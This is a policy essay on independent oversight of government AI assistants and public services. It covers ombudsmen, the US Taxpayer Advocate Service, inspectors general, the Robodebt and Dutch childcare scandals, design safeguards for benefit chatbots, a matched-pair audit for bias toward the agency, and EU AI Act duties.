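There is a good case that assistants widen access. Social Security's phone line is open on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. A care worker on long day shifts may never be free during the line's quieter hours, but she can ask a chatbot about her mother's pension at midnight. Taxpayers checked the IRS's refund tracker about 346 million times in the 2026 season, and no phone line could have handled even a tenth of that.

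Some people also avoid officials out of shame or fear. The consultancy Policy in Practice estimates that about £24 billion of British benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year, partly because of stigma. Josephine McCartney, who runs a children's charity, told Big Issue that asking a chatbot might remove some of that stigma. But Lizzie Cho, who runs a charity in North Kensington, meets people there who fear that technology will lead to their data being misused and affect their benefits.

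This argument supports adding an assistant but not removing staff. Agencies reply that they can't pay for both, and a good assistant does free staff for harder cases. The IRS figures show the harm done when staff leave before the software can do their work. An agency could avoid much of that harm by cutting phone staff only after confirming that the assistant resolves calls, with repeat calls counted as failures.

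An agency could protect people from its own delays by suspending a deadline for anyone who tried to call before the deadline and didn't get through. Phone systems already log incoming numbers, so the agency could identify these callers. Some people would call just to get more time, but they would gain only a few days, and the agency could end the suspension by calling them back.

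## Ombudsmen, taxpayer advocates and inspectors general

A claimant who missed a deadline because the agency didn't answer the phone has a good complaint, but that agency is poorly placed to judge it. She may be able to take it to an *ombudsman*, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies and recommends remedies. American taxpayers also have the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS), which is part of the IRS but takes the taxpayer's side against it. An *inspector general* audits and investigates an American federal agency from within and does not represent anyone.

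All of these offices call themselves independent. Seven questions make that claim easier to check:

- **Appointment.** Who chooses the head of the office?
- **Removal.** Who can dismiss her, and on what grounds?
- **Money.** Who sets her budget and decides how many staff she has?
- **Records.** Can she see the agency's files without its permission?
- **Publication.** Can she publish a finding that the agency dislikes?
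- **Power to bind.** Does the agency have to obey her, or only reply?
- **Confidentiality.** Can she keep what a person tells her from the agency?

An office that is independent of the agency can still be of little use to a claimant if the agency is allowed to ignore the office's findings or read its files.

| | Ombudsman (international standard) | Taxpayer Advocate Service | US inspector general (larger agencies) |
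|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Preferably parliament, by a large majority | Treasury Secretary, after consulting the IRS Commissioner | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Removal | Only for incapacity or misconduct | No fixed term or listed grounds | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons |
| Money | Own budget, adequate to the job | Part of the IRS budget | Own line in the agency's budget |
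| Records | Enforceable right to all relevant material | Works inside IRS systems | Right to agency records, with a few exceptions |
| Publication | Public report to parliament every year | Reports to Congress without prior review | Reports to Congress; the agency head may add comments |
| Power to bind | Recommendations that need a reply | Orders that IRS leaders can overrule | Recommendations |
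| Confidentiality | Left to national law | Advocates may withhold what a taxpayer told them | Protects the identity of staff who complain |

### The Venice Principles

The international standard for ombudsmen is the Venice Principles, 25 rules that the Venice Commission adopted in 2019. The commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe. Its rules are not a treaty, and many countries do not meet them.

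Under the principles, an ombudsman should preferably serve a single term of at least seven years, because one who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Removing her should require at least as large a majority in parliament as electing her did. Governments should not cut her budget mid-year unless they are also cutting the budgets of other state institutions. She should have a legal right to see confidential documents, and complaining to her should be free. Her powers should also cover private companies that deliver public services, which matters when a contractor runs an agency's chatbot.

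The Venice Commission reasonably does not ask governments to make an ombudsman's recommendations binding. If an ombudsman could order a department to pay, the department would want lawyers, hearings and a right of appeal, and the ombudsman's office would become a slow and expensive court. An ombudsman who only recommends can work informally and rely on publicity.

Publicity isn't always enough to secure a remedy. After years of investigation, Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their pension age. In March 2024 the office recommended paying each affected woman between £1,000 and £2,950. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay, arguing that most of the women had known about the change and that compensation could cost up to £10.5 billion. Ministers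 are entitled to worry about a bill of that size, but their refusal left the women without compensation for a failure that an independent official had confirmed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can defeat an ombudsman who has good legal powers. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The records showed yearly earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the department's software divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

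Suppose a man earned $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claimed no benefits. He then lost his job and received an unemployment benefit of about $529 a fortnight for the other half. He was entitled to all of it because he earned nothing while he was claiming. But the software averaged his yearly earnings of $19,500 (13 × $1,500) over 26 fortnights, so it counted him as earning $750 in each fortnight on benefits.

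Under the income test of the time, a claimant could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any of his payment. He lost 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $750 a fortnight would therefore reduce his payment by $372.60 ($75 + $297.60). Over 13 fortnights the department would have calculated an overpayment of about $4,844, roughly 70% of everything it had paid him, although he owed nothing.

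The man could challenge the figure by supplying payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If he couldn't find them or missed the letter, he owed a debt based on the average. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but people on unemployment benefits are unusually likely to have had irregular earnings. Using averages this way was also unlawful, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the proposal might not fit the legislation.

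Many people complained after the department automated the process in 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In its April 2017 report, his office criticised the confusing letters and the poor help for people who struggled with the website, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. It did not settle whether averaging was legal. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years as evidence that the scheme was sound.

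In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes found that the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had behaved in ways designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman. Officials withheld or played down material about the legal doubts. The commission also examined how the Ombudsman's office had let the department comment on drafts and propose wording, some of which appeared in the published report.

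Ombudsmen normally check a draft with the agency to catch factual mistakes, but the department used the process to soften the criticism. Although the Ombudsman had the legal power to demand documents and Parliament protected him from dismissal, he could only demand documents he knew or suspected existed, and the staff who could have told him about them worked for the department.

Holmes recommended legally requiring departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman, and keeping a log of communications between the Ombudsman's office and any department under investigation. The log, a modest reform, would let outsiders see how a finding changed between the draft and the published report. A bill to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers went before Parliament in 2025.

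Meanwhile, in March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, began ruling, correctly, that averaging people's income did not prove a debt. His decisions bound the department in each case, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a level where they would be published. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who won and went on averaging everyone else's income.

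The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for Deanna Amato's debt. In a later class action, a judge found that the government had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch National Ombudsman got the facts largely right about the tax authority's treatment of parents, but this made little difference at first. The authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and from about 2012 it pursued suspected fraud so harshly that a family could lose the whole allowance over a small error. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share might have to return all €10,000.

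In August 2017 the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report whose title translates as *No Power Play but Fair Play*. It described how the authority had stopped payments to 232 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud, then kept them waiting for decisions and mishandled their evidence. Van Zutphen called on the authority to compensate them.

The authority did not do so for more than two years. One of its own lawyers had also advised compensation in 2017, but her superiors set the advice aside. The country's highest administrative court kept approving full repayment until October 2019. The matter became a scandal only after persistent questions from two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered unprecedented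 injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

Van Zutphen did well on most of the seven questions. The Dutch constitution establishes his office, the lower house of parliament appoints its head, and nobody stopped him from publishing. However, he studied only one agency's clients, so his report did not show how many other families the same policy had hurt. The 232 families he studied were no better off, because he could only recommend compensation. If he had been able to order the authority to reconsider their cases by a certain date, he might have exposed the policy two years earlier.

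### The Taxpayer Advocate Service

TAS has something close to that power. Section 7811 of the US tax code lets the National Taxpayer Advocate issue a *Taxpayer Assistance Order* when the way the IRS applies the tax laws is causing, or is about to cause, someone significant hardship. Congress created these orders in 1988. According to the legislative history in the United States Code's *Taxpayer Assistance Orders* (2016), a district director could originally cancel one. Since 1996, only the Advocate, the IRS Commissioner or the Deputy Commissioner has been able to change or cancel an order.

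The woman in Ohio who owes the IRS $9,000 and already spends more than she earns could use one. Suppose her payment plan fails and the IRS starts taking part of her wages. The IRS's *TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), a section of the agency's manual, sets out roughly what would happen next:

1. She asks TAS for help, and a case advocate checks for significant hardship. An immediate threat of harmful action counts, as does a delay of more than 30 days.
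2. The advocate asks the collection staff to stop taking her wages. The tax code requires this when a levy leaves someone in economic hardship.
3. If they refuse, the local taxpayer advocate can order them to release the levy by a set date.
4. The collection staff must comply or appeal with a written explanation. If the Deputy Commissioner overrules the order, he too must give written reasons.
5. The Advocate's next annual report to Congress has to identify any order that the IRS did not honour in time.

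Hardship also includes cases where a system or procedure "fails to operate as intended" or doesn't resolve the taxpayer's problem. A voice bot that keeps disconnecting a caller would plausibly qualify.

A Taxpayer Assistance Order can only require the IRS to reconsider a case, act faster or send the case to a more senior official. It can't settle how much tax someone owes or make the agency accept a smaller sum. Section 7811 also pauses the legal time limits on the disputed action while the National Taxpayer Advocate considers the taxpayer's request, so asking for help may give the IRS a little longer to collect.

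TAS can offer her some confidentiality too. At their first meeting, a local advocate must tell her that the office operates independently of the rest of the IRS. Under section 7803 of the tax code, the advocate may then decide not to tell the IRS what she said, or even that she made contact (IRS, 2025). The DoD's *Taxpayer Advocate Information*, an entry in its register of sensitive government information, explains that an advocate may refuse requests even from criminal tax investigators. The discretion doesn't apply if the advocate believes the taxpayer is using the office to commit fraud, or if someone seeks the information in litigation.

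This rule is unusual for an office inside a tax authority, and it resembles the one in the clinicians' guidelines. It is weaker than a doctor's duty of confidentiality, though, because the advocate can choose whether to keep information private. If the woman mentions some cash work, she has to trust the advocate not to disclose it.

TAS looks much less independent in how its head, the National Taxpayer Advocate, is appointed. The Treasury Secretary chooses the Advocate after consulting the IRS Commissioner and an oversight board, and the Advocate reports to the Commissioner. Career restrictions in the law are meant to compensate. The Advocate can't have worked for the IRS outside TAS in the two years before appointment, and must agree not to work for it for five years after leaving. The IRS manual also distinguishes TAS's statutory powers from those delegated by the Commissioner, who could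 presumably take the delegated powers back.

Legal advice was another weak point, because when TAS and the IRS disagreed about what the law allowed, TAS could ask for an opinion from the IRS Chief Counsel, the IRS's own lawyer. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 997, the "National Taxpayer Advocate Enhancement Act of 2025"* (2025) noted that no law specifically allowed or forbade the Advocate to hire her own lawyers, while a Treasury order required nearly all the department's lawyers to report to its General Counsel. The U.S. Congress' *National Taxpayer Advocate Enhancement Act of 2025* (2025) lets her appoint lawyers who report directly to her. The president signed it on 10 November 2026, according to a White House notice (2026).

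### What the Advocate has achieved

The Advocate's reports go straight to Congress, and by law the IRS, the Treasury and the White House budget office may not review them first, except to check statistics. Erin Collins, the current Advocate, has used this freedom to criticise the IRS's automation. *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which the IRS itself published, relays her finding that the agency sent about 35 million calls to voicebots in 2025. In surveys, only about half of taxpayers found the refund bot helpful, and 40% said the same of the bot for amended returns.

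Her recommendations have a mixed record. Congress enacted three of her proposals in the last weeks of 2025, including one for clearer notices when the IRS corrects an error on a return. According to *National Taxpayer Advocate releases the FY 2026 objectives report* (2025), the IRS agreed to carry out 42 (55%) of the 77 administrative changes she had proposed in 2024.

An agency can agree to a recommendation and still not fix the problem. In her 2023 report, Collins called it "unconscionable" that identity theft victims were waiting nearly 19 months for the IRS to resolve their cases, and the agency agreed to speed up. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* put the average at 21 months. In June 2026 it was still about 20 months, according to Associated Press' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026), compared with the 90 days Collins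 had asked for.

An order can release one woman's wages, but it can't supply the staff to clear hundreds of thousands of cases. For wider problems, the Advocate can issue a *directive* telling the IRS to change a procedure, though IRS leaders can rescind directives as well as orders. In 2022, Collins issued a directive on scanning paper returns and had to appeal to the Commissioner after his deputies responded. The IRS began a broad effort to digitise paper in April 2025.

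### Inspectors general and what auditors can do

Congress created most inspectors general through a 1978 law, after a series of scandals over fraud and waste. They can demand agency records and choose most of their own audits. In some departments, including the Treasury and Homeland Security, the secretary can block an audit that touches sensitive matters such as national security, but Congress must be told.

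These offices are good at finding faults that no single user could see. A debtor whose chat cuts off knows only that hers failed, but the June 2026 audit of the IRS's collection chats counted the failures and showed that the agency had no measure of success. Inspectors general and the Advocate can also support each other's findings. Collins has long criticised the IRS's main measure of phone service, and the tax inspector general's office concluded in August 2025 that the measure does not reflect what callers experience.

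A debtor can't ask the inspector general to argue her case, however, and he may recommend stricter collection in his next report, since he also audits the recovery of unpaid tax. The IRS doesn't have to follow his recommendations. Canada's Auditor General similarly helped taxpayers by testing the chatbot Charlie, but couldn't make anyone fix it either.

The right to publish is also less secure than it looks. An inspector general's office produced the Social Security audit whose longest waiting times were reportedly removed between draft and publication. The earlier figures became public only because a newspaper obtained the draft.

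### Losing independence by dismissal

On the night of 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to each person. Congress had added the second requirement after Donald Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term. In 2025 he gave Congress neither the notice nor the specific reasons.

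Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were illegal. She refused to reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The constitutional argument for the president's position is that voters elect him to run the executive branch, which includes inspectors general, and he can hardly answer for officials he isn't allowed to dismiss. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later brought some back. But an inspector general's job is largely to report what the administration would rather not hear. One who can be dismissed overnight has a strong reason to choose less sensitive subjects, and a court ruling can't show which audits inspectors general never started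 as a result.

The offices survive, and many still publish critical work, but some have new heads with close ties to the people they audit. For instance, Cheryl Mason was an adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before the Senate confirmed her as the department's inspector general in 2025.

In October 2025 the White House budget office also withheld funds from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and websites that carried their reports and hotlines went offline. The office released part of the money after Republican senators objected.

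### Losing independence by cuts

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close three of its oversight offices and dismiss nearly all their staff. One investigated complaints about civil rights, and another dealt with conditions in immigration detention. The third, the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, helped people whose applications had gone wrong at the agency that runs the AI assistant Emma. The department called the offices "internal adversaries" that slowed its work.

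Oversight does slow an agency down, and some of it may duplicate other offices' work, but Congress had created all three offices by law. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would keep performing the offices' legal duties, with a small fraction of the former staff. A department can therefore keep an office's legal powers intact while removing most of the people who use them.

TAS was not singled out for cuts, but its staff fell by 25%, from 1,971 employees in January 2025 to 1,475 in December, while the IRS as a whole shrank by 27%. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* shows that most of the departures came from incentives to resign or retire early, which 455 TAS employees had accepted by June 2025, out of a projected loss of 490.

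If the number of cases stays the same, each remaining employee has about a third more of them. TAS is also losing staff at a bad time, because cuts at the IRS create the delays that people bring to TAS. During the government shutdown in late 2025, most TAS employees had to stop work for over a month, which also delayed the annual report. Currently, a decision to shrink the IRS shrinks TAS too. If the advocate had her own budget, Congress could still cut it, but it would have to decide that taxpayers should have less help.

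### Which parts mattered most

How a government appoints the head of an office seems to matter less than the Venice Principles suggest. Van Zutphen came close to their ideal, but the tax authority could ignore him. The Treasury appointed Collins, but she publishes harsh criticism of one of its agencies every year. Her reports go to Congress unedited, which probably explains more of her frankness than the way she was chosen.

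In the two welfare scandals, access to records and the power to make binding decisions mattered most. Australia's Ombudsman could demand documents, but officials misled him about them. The Dutch Ombudsman learned enough to justify action but couldn't compel it. The Australian tribunal could make binding rulings, but these helped only the people who appealed, because nobody else could read them. An office that could order a remedy for one person and publish its reasons would have had a better chance of success in either country.

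Money and protection from removal do less for any single complaint, but they determine whether anyone is left to receive it. The 2025 dismissals show that a legal protection does little if a court won't reverse a breach, and the cuts at DHS show that an office can lose its staff while the law that created it stays in force.

These conclusions rest on a few famous failures. Recommendations probably work more often than these cases suggest, because there is no scandal or royal commission when an ombudsman persuades a department to drop a bad policy. Agencies accept most recommendations from many ombudsmen. They are most likely to resist recommendations that are expensive to carry out or would require them to admit that a whole policy is unlawful, and those are the cases that hurt the most people.

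### Where to complain about an assistant

Existing offices can take some complaints about government assistants. If GOV.UK Chat gives the claimant in Leeds a wrong answer that costs her money, she can complain to the department that runs it. If she isn't satisfied, she would need to find a member of Parliament willing to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, because the public can't take complaints about government departments there directly. Misleading advice can count as maladministration, and the Ombudsman can recommend that the department compensate her, but she would need to have kept a copy of the answer.

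An asylum seeker in Britain who suspects that an AI summary distorted his interview has fewer options. He can appeal a refusal to a tribunal. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration can examine the tools but doesn't take up individual cases. The inspector is also weakly protected. The Home Secretary receives the inspector's reports and decides when to publish them. In February 2024 the Home Secretary dismissed the inspector, David Neal, for disclosing information to a newspaper. Neal had complained about long delays in publishing his reports, and shortly after his dismissal the Home Office released 13 of them on a single day.

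In the United States, someone misled by Emma, the immigration agency's assistant, could turn to the immigration ombudsman, though that office may no longer have the capacity to respond. The IRS debtor is much better off because the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) can take her case when a bot has failed to resolve it, order the IRS to act and keep what she says from the collection staff. TAS also accepts public reports of problems that affect many taxpayers, such as a phone menu that never mentions hardship status. It is the best equipped of the offices described here to receive complaints about an assistant, and British benefit claimants have no equivalent.

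## Independence safeguards for the assistant itself

The Taxpayer Advocate Service usually gets involved only after a bot has failed someone. A government could also build some of the watchdogs' independence, and the duties clinicians owe their patients, into the assistant from the start. There are six main ways to do this, most of which an agency could adopt separately.

### Giving the assistant to another body

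The most ambitious design removes the assistant from the control of the agency that can punish its users. In Britain, Parliament could give the benefits assistant to a separate body whose head serves a fixed term and whose budget doesn't come from the Department for Work and Pensions. The department would supply its rules and point out factual mistakes. The body would write the assistant's instructions, choose its sources and keep a public log of every change the department requested.

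GOV.UK Chat is already partly independent, because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, doesn't decide benefit claims. But GDS belongs to a ministry, so a minister who disliked an answer could order a change. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) argues that the people who oversee AI in public benefits need real power to modify, suspend or end its use, as well as time, money and training. It also argues that benefit recipients should have a say in whether an agency adopts a system. By that standard, an advisory board that could only comment on a department's chatbot would not be enough.

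A separate body needs its own engineers and benefits lawyers, and it may be slower to update its answers when the rules change. It may also disagree with the department about the law. Suppose its assistant tells the claimant in Leeds that her boyfriend's visits don't make them a couple, and the department later decides that they do. She would owe the overpayment even though she followed an official answer, so the law should at least spare her any penalty.

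### Keeping conversations out of case files

The body that runs the assistant could store conversations in its own database, encrypt them with keys the agency doesn't hold, and keep no code linking them to benefit claims. A statute would bar officials from using the conversations to investigate or penalise the user, except when someone's life is in immediate danger. A privacy notice is not enough, because the agency can rewrite it. Use immunity, which stops prosecutors from using a person's statements against them in court, wouldn't be enough either, because the agency can stop a benefit without going to court.

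Keeping conversations with the assistant out of case files can hurt users who think that telling the assistant something counts as reporting it. A claimant who tells the assistant that her rent has gone up may wait weeks for a payment that nobody is processing. The assistant could offer to draft a short statement, let her correct it, and send it to her case file only when she presses a button. She would get a copy, and the rest of the conversation would stay out of the file.

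Removing names and login codes doesn't make a chat anonymous. A message that mentions a small town, three children and the date of an operation may identify its writer to any official who can search the text. Officials may also break a confidentiality statute. The one covering American tax records did not stop the IRS from passing thousands of them to immigration enforcement. Deleting conversations after a few weeks protects users better than promising to guard them for years, although auditors would have to take their samples before the deletion.

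### A notice before the first message

An honest notice for a department's own assistant might read: "This is an AI system run by the benefits department. Staff can read this chat for 12 months and may use it to check your claim. Press here for confidential advice from someone outside the department."

The notice takes almost no effort to write, but some people will close the chat when they see it, and others will misunderstand it. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes Wanda, a chatbot for WIC, the American food programme for mothers and young children, in New York State. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda thought they were starting an application. Users that confused about what the chatbot does are unlikely to learn from a line of small print who reads their messages. An agency could ask a sample of users, "Who can see this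 chat?", and rewrite the notice until nearly all of them answer correctly. On the phone, the assistant would have to read the notice aloud.

A notice can also accurately describe a bad arrangement. It protects people only if they have another way to get an answer. If a department announced that fraud investigators read everything typed into its assistant, people with no alternative would keep using it.

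### Handing over to an advocate

A fixed list of triggers for the handover is easier to audit than a language model's judgement of when the user's interests diverge from the agency's. The list might include a threatened sanction, a suspected overpayment, an approaching appeal deadline, a debt the user can't afford and any admission of an offence. When one of these came up, the assistant would offer to connect the user with an independent adviser and, if she agreed, send the adviser a summary she had approved. A button offering the same help should be visible throughout, since the list will miss some cases.

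Advisers are the expensive part. If a hypothetical assistant had a million conversations a year and 2% led to a handover, advisers would get 20,000 cases. At two hours each, those cases would take 40,000 hours, or about 27 people each spending 1,500 hours a year on cases. A national agency could afford this, but few charities could without new money.

New York's experience with Wanda also shows that connecting users to a person may not help them much. The state tried adding live chat with staff, but local agencies run the programme and the state's staff had no access to those agencies' systems, so they often had to refer people onward again. The state and Code for America decided to improve the chatbot and website instead. An outside advocate would have even less access, so the user would need a quick way to authorise her to see the file.

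Referring a user to an advocate could harm the user if the agency recorded it. A fraud team might treat the referral as a sign that the person has something to hide, so it should stay out of the case file.

### Publishing instructions and test results

An agency can publish and date each version of the instructions it gives the model. Anyone could then see whether the agency had forbidden the assistant to discuss appeals or hardship. The agency would have some reason to keep parts secret, such as descriptions of its security filters, and an outside auditor could check that it withheld nothing else.

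An assistant with fair instructions can still give unfair answers. If the pages it searches describe payment plans at length and mention hardship relief in one line, its answers will probably emphasize payment plans too. Someone therefore has to test what the assistant tells people.

American states have done little of this testing in public. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) found chatbots for unemployment claimants in 25 states and asked each of them three questions. Only 14 gave a useful answer about how to apply. Eight explained which documents a claimant needs, and six gave a relevant answer about someone who quits because of ill health. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three.

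Five of the states appeared to use generative AI. Their chatbots did better on the three questions, so the researchers asked them 11 harder ones:

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Eleven questions are too few to rank the states reliably, but they are enough to reveal serious mistakes. Florida requires claimants' total earnings to be at least 1.5 times what they earned in their best quarter. The researchers described a claimant who had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in her best quarter, so she needed $4,500. Florida's chatbot stated the rule correctly but answered that $7,000 was not enough. A real claimant who got that answer might have given up on a benefit she was owed.

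### Evaluation as due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property, including benefits she is entitled to, without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process is due by weighing three factors: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't assess the second factor if it has never measured how often its software is wrong. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it is probably unconstitutional when the AI meaningfully affects whether people receive or lose benefits.

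Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, with an error rate of 93%, and the state's Court of Appeals eventually held that using untested automated decisions violated the due process clause of the state constitution. This due process argument is harder to apply to a chatbot. If an answer from Florida's chatbot discourages someone from applying, the state hasn't formally denied them anything, and a judge may see no decision to review. A statute would therefore be a more secure basis than due process for a duty to test information assistants.

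Testing on this scale is possible, because the IRS has done it for decades. The agency began giving tax help by phone in 1974. In 1978, a congressional committee asked Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check whether callers got correct answers. The first small study put accuracy at 87%. The auditors then asked more and better questions, and in 1987 they found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete.

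The IRS often objected to how the auditors ran their surveys, so in 1988 it set up its own system of test calls. The GAO checked the results against its own and found them reliable. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls. For 2023, Ho and colleagues cite two accuracy figures for tax law questions, 90.4% and 91.4%.

This worked because an outsider began testing earlier than the agency wanted and then checked the agency's own tests. The IRS could measure its chatbots in the same way. But accurate answers help only the people who receive them, so evaluators also have to count the people who leave without an answer.

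Evaluating an assistant also requires a fair comparison. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a back-office tool at Colorado's labour department that drafted follow-up questions for officials to send to claimants and employers. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers who didn't know how each draft was made preferred the tool's own drafts to the ones officials had originally sent. They preferred the originals in 31%. The officials in the trial also liked the tool.

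In Colorado's trial, officials beat the original drafts both with the AI tool and without it, and the tool made no measurable difference to their average speed or quality. If Colorado had compared the tool only with its past work, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that its staff could apparently make on their own. Managers chose only eight officials for the trial, so it could have missed a small benefit, and there were signs that the tool helped officials who had been writing weaker questions.

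### A test for divergence

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a bias towards the agency. When Ho and colleagues asked Colorado's chatbot about quitting a job for health reasons, it replied that people who leave without a good reason attributable to the employer are generally disqualified from benefits. It added that quitting just to obtain benefits is fraud and could bring criminal penalties. A grader might find nothing false in this reply, but someone too ill to work could easily decide not to apply after reading it.

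An auditor could test for this bias with matched pairs of questions. In one question of each pair, the user's best lawful option costs the agency money. In the other, the facts are almost the same but the best option suits both sides. Neither question mentions the option by name. For example:

- A woman owes the IRS $9,000 and spends $250 a month more than she earns. Her best option is hardship status.
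- A woman owes the IRS $9,000 and has $300 left over each month. Her best option is a payment plan.

An independent expert on tax or benefits would decide the best option for each question in advance. The auditor would put the questions to the assistant without revealing that they were a test. Two graders would then score each answer without knowing which half of the pair they were looking at. The assistant would get a point only if its answer named the best option and explained how to ask for it.

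Here is an example with invented numbers. An auditor runs 40 pairs and gets these results:

| Which answers mention the best option | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 16 |
| Only the one that suits both sides | 18 |
| Only the one that costs the agency money | 2 |
| Neither | 4 |

The assistant mentions the best option in 34 of the 40 questions where it suits both sides (85%), but in only 18 of the 40 where it costs the agency money (45%). The difference, 40 percentage points, is the *divergence gap*. A chatbot that was generally unreliable would miss both kinds of option about equally often. In 20 pairs, only one answer mentions the best option. With an even-handed assistant, that would be the answer that suits both sides about half the time. Here it is 18 times out of 20, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tests.

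The gap doesn't prove that anyone intended it. The auditor could rerun the costly questions with neutral instructions and the same source pages. If the assistant then mentioned 30 of the 40 options (another invented figure), the agency's instructions would account for 12 of the 16 missing answers. The other four could come from the pages or the underlying model.

Agencies could game the test by having the assistant mention hardship status to everyone. To catch this, the auditor should add questions from people who clearly don't qualify and mark the assistant down if it suggests hardship status to them. She should also keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Since a generative assistant can answer the same question differently each time, she might ask each one five times. With 80 questions, that makes 400 answers. If two graders each score every answer, at three minutes per answer,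 they need 40 hours in total, which is little work for an agency that handles millions of calls.

The test works best where experts agree on the right answer. Experts may not agree about the couple in Leeds, and the auditor should leave such cases out or accept several answers. The test would also miss an assistant that mentions the right option in a discouraging tone, unless the graders score tone.

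### Assistants on the user's side

Legal aid offices and charities can run assistants that are independent of the state. In Chicago, the Law Center for Better Housing runs Rentervention, whose chatbot answers tenants' questions and can connect them with free legal help. Ho and colleagues mention a political advocacy group's benefits chatbot for Rhode Islanders. The British charity Citizens Advice has tried a more cautious design called Caddy, which drafts answers for the charity's advisers that a supervisor then checks. The government, whose AI unit helped develop Caddy, reported that supervisors approved about 80% of its answers.

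None of these projects seems to have published good evidence that users ended up with more money or kept their homes. The best indirect evidence is the Los Angeles experiment, in which accurate suggestions helped nonprofit caseworkers and incorrect ones misled them. That is a stronger case for giving AI to advisers than to claimants, who would find the mistakes even harder to spot.

A law centre's assistant could give the strategic advice that a department's assistant shouldn't. If lawyers direct its use, conversations with it are more likely to be privileged than a chat with a commercial product. But the law centre would have to keep the assistant up to date with thousands of pages of changing rules, and it might be sued by people who lost money by following a wrong answer. Many claimants would never hear of the law centre's assistant unless the department's assistant linked to it.

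### What the law requires now

**European Union.** Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that a public authority counts as a provider if it develops a chatbot itself and puts it into service under its own name. The requirement doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use those systems to report a crime.

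This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and people must get the information by their first interaction. It requires much less than the notice described above, since a provider can comply without revealing who reads the chat. It also excludes non-AI automation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update European Commission adopts guidelines on Article 50 transparency*, so a purely scripted chatbot would probably fall outside it.

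The AI Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight and accuracy standards. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list as high-risk AI that evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits, or that grants or denies those benefits. Some uses in policing and migration are also high-risk. The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not affect the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

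A chatbot that only explains benefit rules would normally not be high-risk. A system used in a listed area can also be exempt from the stricter duties if it doesn't materially influence the decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives sorting documents and supplying references to regulations as examples. An EU asylum authority might claim this exemption for a tool like the Home Office's interview summariser. That claim should fail, because a summary that leaves out an arrest can easily change the result. Having an official make the final decision would not exempt the tool either, since human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

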